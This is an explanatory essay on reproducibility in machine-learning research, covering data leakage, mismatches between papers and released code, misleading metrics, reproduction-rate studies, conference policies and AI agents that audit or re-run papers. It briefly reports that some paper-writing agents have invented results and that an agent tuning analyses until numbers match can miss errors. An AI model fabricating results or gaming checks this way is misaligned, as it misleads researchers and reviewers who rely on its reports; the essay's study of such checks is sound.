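Scaling the data before splitting hardly matters here, although it is a textbook example of leakage. The gene example is close to a worst case, with 50 genes per patient and no real signal, so its jump from 50% to 86% is much larger than the typical effect of choosing features too early. Roth found that this mistake made almost no difference at the usual number of features. The study didn't cover images or text, so these results may not carry over to them.

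#### Four papers on civil war

Even a small leak can overturn a conclusion that depends on a small difference. Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. They then read both the papers and their code.

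Four of the 12 papers had errors, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in, and the fourth had included features that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

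All four papers had appeared in leading political-science journals. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the errors just by reading the papers.

### Code that differs from the paper

A script can also reproduce a number exactly while running a different method from the one the paper describes. The reader then credits the result to the wrong method. TAMI's unused gamma setting and the disabled LayerNorm Scaling are examples from released code. Finding such a mismatch requires comparing the code with the text, which takes a long time in a large repository.

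AuditOwl, which Iversen and colleagues used on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, automates that comparison. A language-model agent checks the paper's claims against the code in the repository. A separate pass then tries to refute each finding to remove false alarms. Each remaining finding points to a place in the paper and a place in the code, and about half include a small program that the agent wrote to test the alleged problem.

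AuditOwl rated 388 (64%) of the 609 discrepancies it reported as high or medium severity. Most concerned missing code or a difference between what the paper describes and what the code does, and others were bugs or serious errors of method. A re-run would often expose missing code, because the script would stop or leave some numbers out, but it wouldn't expose a complete program that runs a different method from the one in the paper.

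The human check of 120 findings found few false alarms. With a sample of that size, the true share of incorrect findings could plausibly be as high as 6%, but the warnings would still be worth reading. The severity ratings are less certain because the reported error rates cover only whether a finding was wrong or trivial.

Those rates also don't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. Results on a test called SciCoQA give some idea of how hard discrepancies are to find. Stanford University's *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best system found 43 (46.7%) of the test's 92 real discrepancies between papers and code. If an auditor misses 53% of real discrepancies, its failure to report one should only roughly halve the odds that it exists, even if the auditor never gives a false alarm.

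*Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which inspects the repository behind an agent-written paper, runs the code, and uses both kinds of evidence to judge whether the paper and its code agree.

### Twenty errors found with Artisan

Baek and Pradel found another group of errors while using Artisan, their agent for writing reproduction scripts. In 20 tables from 13 of their 23 software-engineering papers, the artifact's output disagreed with the published numbers although the reproduction script seemed correct. They traced the disagreements to four causes:

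| Cause | Tables | Example: paper | Example: artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors released different code or data from what they had used | 9 | 100 | 68 |
| Someone copied a number wrongly | 5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong rounding | 4 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Error in the released code or data | 2 | 1,701 | 1,543 |

Baek and Pradel reported 16 cases, excluding rounding errors, to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14. All 13 papers had passed an artifact evaluation and held a badge for reusable artifacts, so the evaluators evidently hadn't compared every number. In one case, the paper gave a value of 8.13 × 10²⁸⁵⁹⁶⁰ where the artifact gave 8.58 × 10⁵⁰⁶.

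Re-running finds some errors if someone compares the whole table, but only errors that make the paper and the artifact disagree. If both contain the same error, the numbers match.

#### P-values saved too early

A case outside the 20 shows how narrow that difference can be. One of the papers, by Zid and colleagues, has two tables of p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as strong as the observed one if there is really no effect. Researchers who test many effects will get some small p-values by luck, so they often adjust them upwards. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one in position i by m/i. (If a later product is smaller, the earlier one takes that value instead.)

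The paper reports adjusted p-values in both tables. In simplified form, the released code did this:

```r
# Table 3: adjust, then save
p <- p.adjust(p, "BH")
saved <- p

# Table 5: save, then adjust
saved <- p
p <- p.adjust(p, "BH")
```

For Table 5, the program saves the values before it adjusts them. Changing `p` afterwards doesn't change the saved copy, so the output contains the raw p-values. With five invented p-values, the difference would be:

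| Raw | Multiplier | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5/1 | 0.015 |
| 0.022 | 5/2 | 0.055 |
| 0.034 | 5/3 | 0.057 |
| 0.047 | 5/4 | 0.059 |
| 0.600 | 5/5 | 0.600 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, four of the raw values count as significant, but only one of the adjusted values does.

In the real case, the published table was right, but the released code left out an adjustment, so the numbers didn't match. Artisan's agent first submitted the raw values, learned that they were wrong, noticed that the paper used adjusted ones, and added the missing step to its own script. If the paper had reported the raw values, a re-run would have matched every digit and the table would have overstated the findings. An agent that changes the analysis until the numbers match would miss this error, because it would stop once it matched the wrong numbers.

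### Faulty metrics

A script can calculate a metric correctly even when the metric is misleading. If 95% of patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds no disease. Kapoor and Narayanan note that four of their 22 reviews reported problems with the choice of metric. Changing the metric also changed the ranking of the models on 31% of Roth's datasets.

Sometimes authors use the same metric but calculate it on different data. Photographs of the retina show a bright circle on a black background, and programs that trace the retina's blood vessels label every pixel. Suppose a program labels 94% of the pixels inside the circle correctly and the black border makes up 30% of the image. Including the border, which is trivially easy to label, raises the accuracy to 95.8%. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, report that a flaw related to this circle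 had biased the ranking of methods in almost all of the more than 100 papers they analyzed.

Checking whether reported scores are arithmetically possible can reveal errors without anyone running the code. In one example, a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8474. To four decimal places, 932 correct answers would give 0.8473 and 933 would give 0.8482. No whole number of correct answers gives 0.8474, so either the score or the description of the test is wrong. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports that Fazekas and Kovács used this kind of check on 100 highly cited papers in medical image processing and found inconsistencies in about 30%.

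Scores that a re-run reproduces may still be misleading. If authors save the prediction for each test case, as in last-mile reproduction, readers can calculate any metric they prefer.

### Weak baselines and the best of many runs

Papers usually claim that a new method beats an older one, called the baseline. Most methods have settings that need tuning, and authors have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. A re-run uses the same settings, so it can reproduce the reported improvement even if the baseline was poorly tuned.

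*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) describes a test in which Melis and colleagues automatically tuned several language models to compare them fairly. They found that a standard LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s, might be as good as recent models that had supposedly surpassed it. A reader could not have learned this from the log of the final runs. She would need a record of every setting tried for each method, or would have to tune the baseline again.

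A successful re-run also does not reveal selective reporting. Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the authors run the baseline once and report the best of ten runs of their own method, their method will be ahead 10 times out of 11, and its average lead will be 0.6 points. A script that uses the same seeds as the reported runs will reproduce the reported lead every time.

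In Roth's datasets, the gain from picking the best of ten seeds had vanished by 5,000 rows, so this problem mainly affects small tables. But the neural networks that Coakley and Gundersen trained varied between seeds even on larger datasets. Re-running the code with new seeds would expose a lucky result. A complete record of the runs, preferably one that the authors can't edit, would also show how many they discarded.

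### Results that hold on one dataset

A result can be correct for its test set and still not hold on other data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital performed worse on images from another, because the hospitals produced the images slightly differently. Re-running the original evaluation would have confirmed the original score without revealing this problem.

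Even a new test set that closely imitates the old one can give a different score. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Roth puts the drop in accuracy at 11 to 14 percentage points for every model, and attributes it to years of repeated use of the old test set. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably a little harder. Either way, a model's score on the old test set was a poor guide to its score on new photographs.

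Small test sets also make results uncertain. One of the 12 civil-war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and found that the model wasn't significantly better than the models it was compared with. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons. A reader can calculate the interval for this paper from the saved predictions, but would need new data to narrow it.

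### Re-running or replicating independently

Some researchers conclude that the effort spent on re-running would be better spent elsewhere. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (Drummond, 2009), re-running the authors' code is the weakest way to confirm a result, and regenerating a paper's tables does little to validate it. (Drummond calls re-running "replicability" and uses "reproducibility" for what is here called independent replication.)

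Drummond uses the speed of light as an example. In 1671, Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as irregularities in the moon's motion. Repeating the observations with Rømer's telescope would not have settled the matter. More than 50 years later, Bradley found a shift in the positions of stars that a finite speed of light could also explain. This convinced most scientists, because nothing peculiar to Jupiter could have caused the shift.

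Suppose a new team writes its own code and tests the gene model on new patients. Using invented probabilities, say the team has a 0.6 chance of confirming the original accuracy if the model works, since the new code may have its own faults, and a 0.05 chance if that accuracy came from a leak. Confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of the model working. A successful re-run of the original script has a ratio of 1, because it is equally likely in either case.

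A failed replication is harder to interpret because the new team may have made a mistake, so its ratio is 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42. New code alone may not reveal the leak. If the paper tells readers to choose the ten best genes before splitting the patients, a team that follows these instructions with the same 100 patients will repeat the leak.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested how far a conclusion can depend on details that a re-run holds fixed. They trained ten types of image classifier on six datasets, with ten seeds each. The seed affected the ranking most on easy datasets, such as handwritten digits, and less on a harder one. The ranking also depended on the dataset, and the best model on one often wasn't the best on another. A researcher who fixed the seed and used one dataset could publish a ranking that anyone could regenerate exactly but that a slightly different experiment would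 contradict.

#### Whether shared code does harm

*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) argues that shared code can make independent replication less likely. If authors release no code, other people must rebuild a method from the paper before they can use it, and each success confirms that the description works. Released code lets readers use the method without understanding it and lets authors leave awkward details out of the paper. Reviewers may run the code, see that it works, and never check that it matches the text.

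Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a widely used program from 2013 that represents words as lists of numbers. The paper and the code don't perform the same steps, but it took six years for anyone to document this publicly. They think researchers would have noticed sooner without the code, because their own versions would have failed and word2vec's authors would have had to explain why. They also point to Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. Many people have successfully rebuilt it, but neither the paper nor the code explains how its authors chose the default settings, which later work showed were not always good.

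They acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for their view and don't know how to design a good experiment to test it. The word2vec example also supports the opposite conclusion. Without the code, researchers would have known that their own versions didn't work, but they couldn't have shown that the paper described a program different from the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan count a finding as reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, so a script that reproduces a bug fails their standard. They still want authors to share working code, so that people looking for errors don't have to get it running first. They also propose a 21-question form in which authors explain why their model has no data leakage, and point out that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. The civil-war study is the best evidence for this position, because it found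 errors that could not be seen from the papers alone.

Shared material can also spread errors, as it did in the two civil-war papers that reused a dataset with the gaps already filled in. Raff and Farris also object that code is harder to understand than well-written prose. It still is for people, but automated auditors such as AuditOwl now make searching code for problems much easier. Drummond's view that fraud was too rare to justify re-running looks weaker for papers written by agents, because some agents have often invented results.

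A working script is often the quickest way to find out why a claim is false, although independent replication provides stronger evidence that a claim is true. In the gene example, a skeptic without the code could spend weeks building her own version and get 50% accuracy, and the authors could reply that she had built it badly. With the script, she can move the gene selection after the line that splits the patients, restrict it to the training set, and run the script again. If the accuracy falls from 85% to about 50%, the authors can check her result in minutes by repeating the test.

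## How often machine-learning results can be regenerated, and what conferences require

A skeptic can move the gene selection and repeat the test only if the authors released a script that still runs. Estimates of how often machine-learning results can be regenerated vary widely, mostly because the studies gave people different materials and defined success differently.

### 255 papers without the authors' code

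Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote the code himself over six years and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before his own worked, so the replications were independent.

He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speedups, the same order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claimed 700-fold one. When a paper compared methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match the paper's. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the reported ones. By these standards he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

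Raff chose papers on topics that interested him, and every result depends partly on his skills. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, he writes that he couldn't reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but doesn't believe those fields are irreproducible. He considers his success rate a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he failed.

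Raff emailed 50 authors with questions and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, so their help may not explain the whole gap. A reproduction script would let readers answer many such questions themselves, including which settings the authors used.

Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their authors' code, and he was no more likely to succeed when they had released it. This suggests that authors who release code don't describe their methods much better than other authors do, but it isn't evidence against releasing code.

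### 22 highly cited papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They used the original authors' materials where they could find them, but didn't contact those authors.

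Seven of these papers had public code and data, and the team reproduced six of them (86%), five fully and one partly. The other 15 had only public data, and the team reproduced five (33%), one fully and four partly. A reproduction counted as full if every experiment the team finished supported the original conclusion, even if the numbers differed, and as partial if at least one did. The team finished all the experiments for only three of the 22 papers.

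Untidy or incomplete code rarely prevented the team from reproducing results, as long as people could read it. Problems with data did more harm. The team failed in all five cases where the online dataset didn't match the paper's description, and in all four where the paper didn't explain how the data was split.

With so few papers, the rates are very uncertain. Six successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 97%. Gundersen and colleagues also mention a study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers using shared code and data, and succeeded with only 25%.

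### An estimate for 56,800 papers

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to record what was documented in 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, published from 2014 to 2024. They did not rerun the papers' experiments. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with open data but no code fell from 57% to 27%.

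They then assumed that the success rates from the 22 highly cited papers hold for every conference and year:

2014: 0.11 × 86% + 0.57 × 33% ≈ 28%

2024: 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

Papers with private data add nothing to either sum, so the formula in effect treats them as impossible to reproduce.

The result depends heavily on the two success rates. The table repeats the calculation with other values that the same 22 papers could support:

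| Assumed success rates | Code and data | Data only | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and partial successes | 6 of 7 | 5 of 15 | 28% | 64% |
| Full successes only | 5 of 7 | 1 of 15 | 12% | 48% |
| Low ends of the 95% intervals | 49% | 15% | 14% | 35% |
| High ends of the 95% intervals | 97% | 58% | 44% | 78% |

The estimate rises in every row because more authors shared code and every row is based on the assumption that shared code helps reproduction. The increase in sharing is well supported, but nobody has measured whether the success rate for papers with code stayed the same over those ten years. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say they found no better data for an estimate on this scale.

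The language model also counted code as open if the paper linked to it, without checking the link. Hicsonmez and colleagues tried the links in papers from NeurIPS 2024. Of 4,035 papers, 3,479 seemed to link to code. They could download a repository for 2,621, and 2,056 of those (51% of all the papers) contained training or test code. Some of the failed links probably never pointed to the paper's own code, but many papers that count as sharing code evidently provide none that a reader could run.

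By Hicsonmez and colleagues' own counts, code sharing fell in 2025 at three of the five conferences they studied, although they report a marked decline at all five. The share of papers with code fell from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, and by about two points between 2024 and 2025 at CVPR (also computer vision) and NeurIPS. It stayed at 53% at ICLR and 44% at ICML.

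### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Materials | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | paper, no authors' code | own code confirms at least 75% of claims | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | paper, code and data | at least one experiment supports the conclusion | 86% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | paper and data | at least one experiment supports the conclusion | 33% |
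| Coakley and colleagues, for 2024 | text of the paper | none, inferred from sharing | 64% |

Raff's 63.5% and the estimated 64% for 2024 are close by coincidence and don't confirm each other. Raff's figure is the share of papers, mostly older ones, that an experienced programmer could rebuild from the text. The 2024 figure is a guess at how often strangers would succeed with newer papers, usually using the authors' code.

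The rates from RECLAIM (41% for the best agent when authors had released everything), the ICML 2026 challenge (12%) and the ICSE artifacts (14%) also measure different things. An average of all these figures would mostly reflect the choice of studies and wouldn't describe any actual group of papers.

Even one study can yield several success rates. Gundersen and colleagues report 32% for Collberg and Proebsting's study of computer-systems research, while Coakley and colleagues report 48.3%, presumably because they chose different criteria within the study.

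The best starting point for estimating a particular paper's reproduction rate is the study whose materials and standard are closest to the reader's own. Raff's is probably not the closest for a reader who has a script, the data and a strict tolerance.

### Medicine and economics

Medical researchers share code much less often. OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* review of about 4,000 studies of models that predict patients' outcomes. The review found that 12% of the studies shared code, and that this code was rarely reproducible. Patient privacy is a weaker reason for withholding code than for withholding data.

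Leading economics journals, by contrast, have for years required a replication package with each article. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to work through 4,452 packages from five such journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%.

A flagged article's conclusion may still be right. An economics article can contain hundreds of numbers. If one has 200, each with an independent 0.75% chance of differing from the package's output, the chance of at least one mismatch is 78%. The flags do show that requiring a package doesn't ensure that every published number matches its output.

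Besides re-running the analyses, Schwartz and colleagues used the packages for a test that requires both code and data. For 1,908 articles, they tested how removing a single unit from the data affects the results. In 963 of them, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

### What conferences ask for, and who runs the code

The three largest machine-learning conferences ask authors about reproducibility but don't assign anyone to test it. NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist that includes questions on reproducibility, but tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper. It also encourages authors to submit code, which reviewers may ignore. Ideally the code should run on its own, and authors are asked to explain if it doesn't.

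For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI but only recommends one on reproducibility. It encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require reviewers to look at it. ICML introduced a checklist in 2023. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, ICML promises to take the availability of code into account but lets reviewers decide whether to open the supplementary material. They think reviewers who do look at code mostly browse it for details missing from the paper.

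Some conferences in related fields have similar rules. IJCAI, a general AI conference, encourages authors to share code and data but accepts papers without them if the results are reproducible in principle. ICSE, a software engineering conference, asks every author for a section on data availability but reviews papers the same way whether or not they share anything. VLDB, a database conference, requires code.

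The ACM awards separate badges for releasing an artifact and for testing it. "Artifacts Available" requires only that the authors put the artifact in a public archive. For "Artifacts Evaluated", someone has to check that it is documented, complete and working. For "Results Reproduced", another team has to obtain the paper's main results using the authors' artifacts, within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment. "Results Replicated" requires another team to do this without the authors' artifacts.

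Many systems, security and software-engineering conferences award such badges through artifact evaluation. After a paper is accepted, volunteers install its artifact, run it and often ask the authors to fix problems. Authors usually choose whether to take part, and their paper stays accepted even if the artifact fails. The volunteers may not compare every number, as the mismatches found with Artisan show.

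| Rule or program | Who runs the code? |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR main tracks | nobody, unless a reviewer chooses to |
| "Artifacts Available" badge | nobody |
| "Artifacts Evaluated" badge | volunteers, to see that it works |
| "Results Reproduced" badge | another team, to obtain the main results |
| NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track | researchers who study an already published paper |

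#### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that reproduction studies seldom earn credit in a field that rewards novelty. The organizers want to give people a reason to do them, and they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

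NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says that the journal TMLR must already have accepted a reproducibility study before it goes through a light check for suitability. Studies may cover papers published since 2025 at leading conferences and journals. The call strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge track has accepted 16 papers for presentation on December 10, 2026 (*MLRC 2026*, 2026). The best-paper award went to the study that introduced AuditOwl. Two papers reproduce the same work on interpreting neural networks, and another two reproduce the same fairness method. The track rewards people who check results, but it puts little pressure on other researchers because their work has almost no chance of being checked this way. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025.

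### Whether requirements help

Coakley and colleagues examined whether checklists had an effect at five conferences. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023; for ICLR, they counted the optional statement introduced in 2022. At each conference, they compared the yearly rate of improvement in seven items, including code, data and hardware, before and after the change. The rate was higher afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, about what chance would produce. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it.

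Only hardware descriptions began improving faster at every conference, with the gain at NeurIPS rising from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Describing hardware takes one sentence, whereas releasing working code takes days, which probably explains why a form changed hardware descriptions more than code release.

This is fairly good evidence that checklists didn't transform code sharing, but the test could miss a smaller effect. A checklist that raised sharing once, without changing the later trend, might not produce a steeper slope. Open data had little room left to grow, and the period after ICML introduced its checklist covered only two years. Authors at other conferences may also have responded to the NeurIPS checklist before their own conference introduced one. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier report by Pineau and colleagues that found more shared code after the checklists were introduced.

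None of this shows what a stricter rule would do, because these conferences have never required code. Gundersen and colleagues propose that authors share both code and data by default and justify any exception. A conference could then reject outright any paper with a poor justification. The rule would most obviously affect the 27% of papers in 2024 that used open data but shared no code. If code were released for all of them, and the 86% success rate held for them too, the estimate for 2024 would rise from 64% to 78%.

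The 86% figure might not hold for authors who shared code only under pressure, since they could upload something incomplete. Companies may also take their papers elsewhere. Drummond objects that such a rule would make acceptance depend on narrow technical criteria. The economics journals partly answer all three objections. They have kept their prestige and still judge articles on their ideas. Many packages don't match the articles perfectly, but outsiders can now find the mismatches. But economists rarely need weeks on hundreds of GPUs, so a rule that works for them may not suit the largest machine-learning experiments.

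### Verifying what nobody can reproduce

Requiring code will not make every result reproducible, because some depend on private data, a closed model or a very large training run. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences at least verify the records of such experiments, in two stages.

Reviewers can compare the paper with logs that include the dataset size, the training settings, the loss over time and the final scores. Suppose a paper describes 90 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 250. Each epoch takes 200 steps, so the log should end at step 18,000. If it shows the same batch size but ends at step 24,000, the run either lasted 120 epochs or used more images than the paper reports.

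In the second stage, authors submit their model's predictions and the code that scores them, preferably as an online notebook. Reviewers do a last-mile reproduction by running the notebook. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes with a short script and 45 to 60 minutes with a longer one.

The conference would then publish a rating with the paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "unavailable". Authors who can't supply the material would have to explain why. CVPR 2026 already lets authors upload logs, but mainly to record how much computing power they use.

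The proposal takes little effort and would catch copying errors, faulty metrics and some undisclosed training. It wouldn't stop a determined forger, and Hicsonmez and colleagues say that their rating certifies neither the training nor the authenticity of the outputs. Authors who could release code might also settle for a good rating instead. A conference could prevent this by accepting logs without code only from authors who have a valid reason to withhold it.

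### Cheaper checks by agents

Until recently, the main argument against testing every paper was the labor involved. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social-science papers. The system it presents splits the job among four agents. One installs the software and works out the order of the scripts, another runs them and saves the results, a third compares the results with the paper, and the last writes a report. The second agent edits only copies of the scripts, so a person can see what it changed.

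AI agents have quickly improved at running papers' released code. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, asks agents to run the code of 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine and answer questions about the output. At first, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after people corrected grading errors, and its creators considered the benchmark solved.

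The code in the test is known to work, so a high score doesn't mean that agents can repair bad artifacts or tell whether a result supports a claim. Both were common difficulties in RECLAIM and the ICML 2026 challenge.

A large conference can now afford to check whether results can be regenerated, at least for small experiments. At ReproBridge's price of about $140 per package, packaging all 5,290 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $740,000, plus the cost of the GPUs. Hicsonmez and colleagues discuss a central server that would run authors' code and use a language model to look for hard-coded answers, but they consider it too expensive and complex for the near future. Their view seems too pessimistic for experiments that fit on one GPU. A conference could also start by checking a random sample of papers, which would give all authors a reason to prepare a working script.

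Someone would still have to review the agents' findings before they affected a paper, because some of the errors that agents reported in the ICML 2026 challenge were the agents' own mistakes. The rules would also need to change, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted code to any language model it hasn't approved.

Agents also don't reduce the computing time that training needs. An agent can install the software for a three-week training run in an hour, but the run will still take three weeks on the same hardware.
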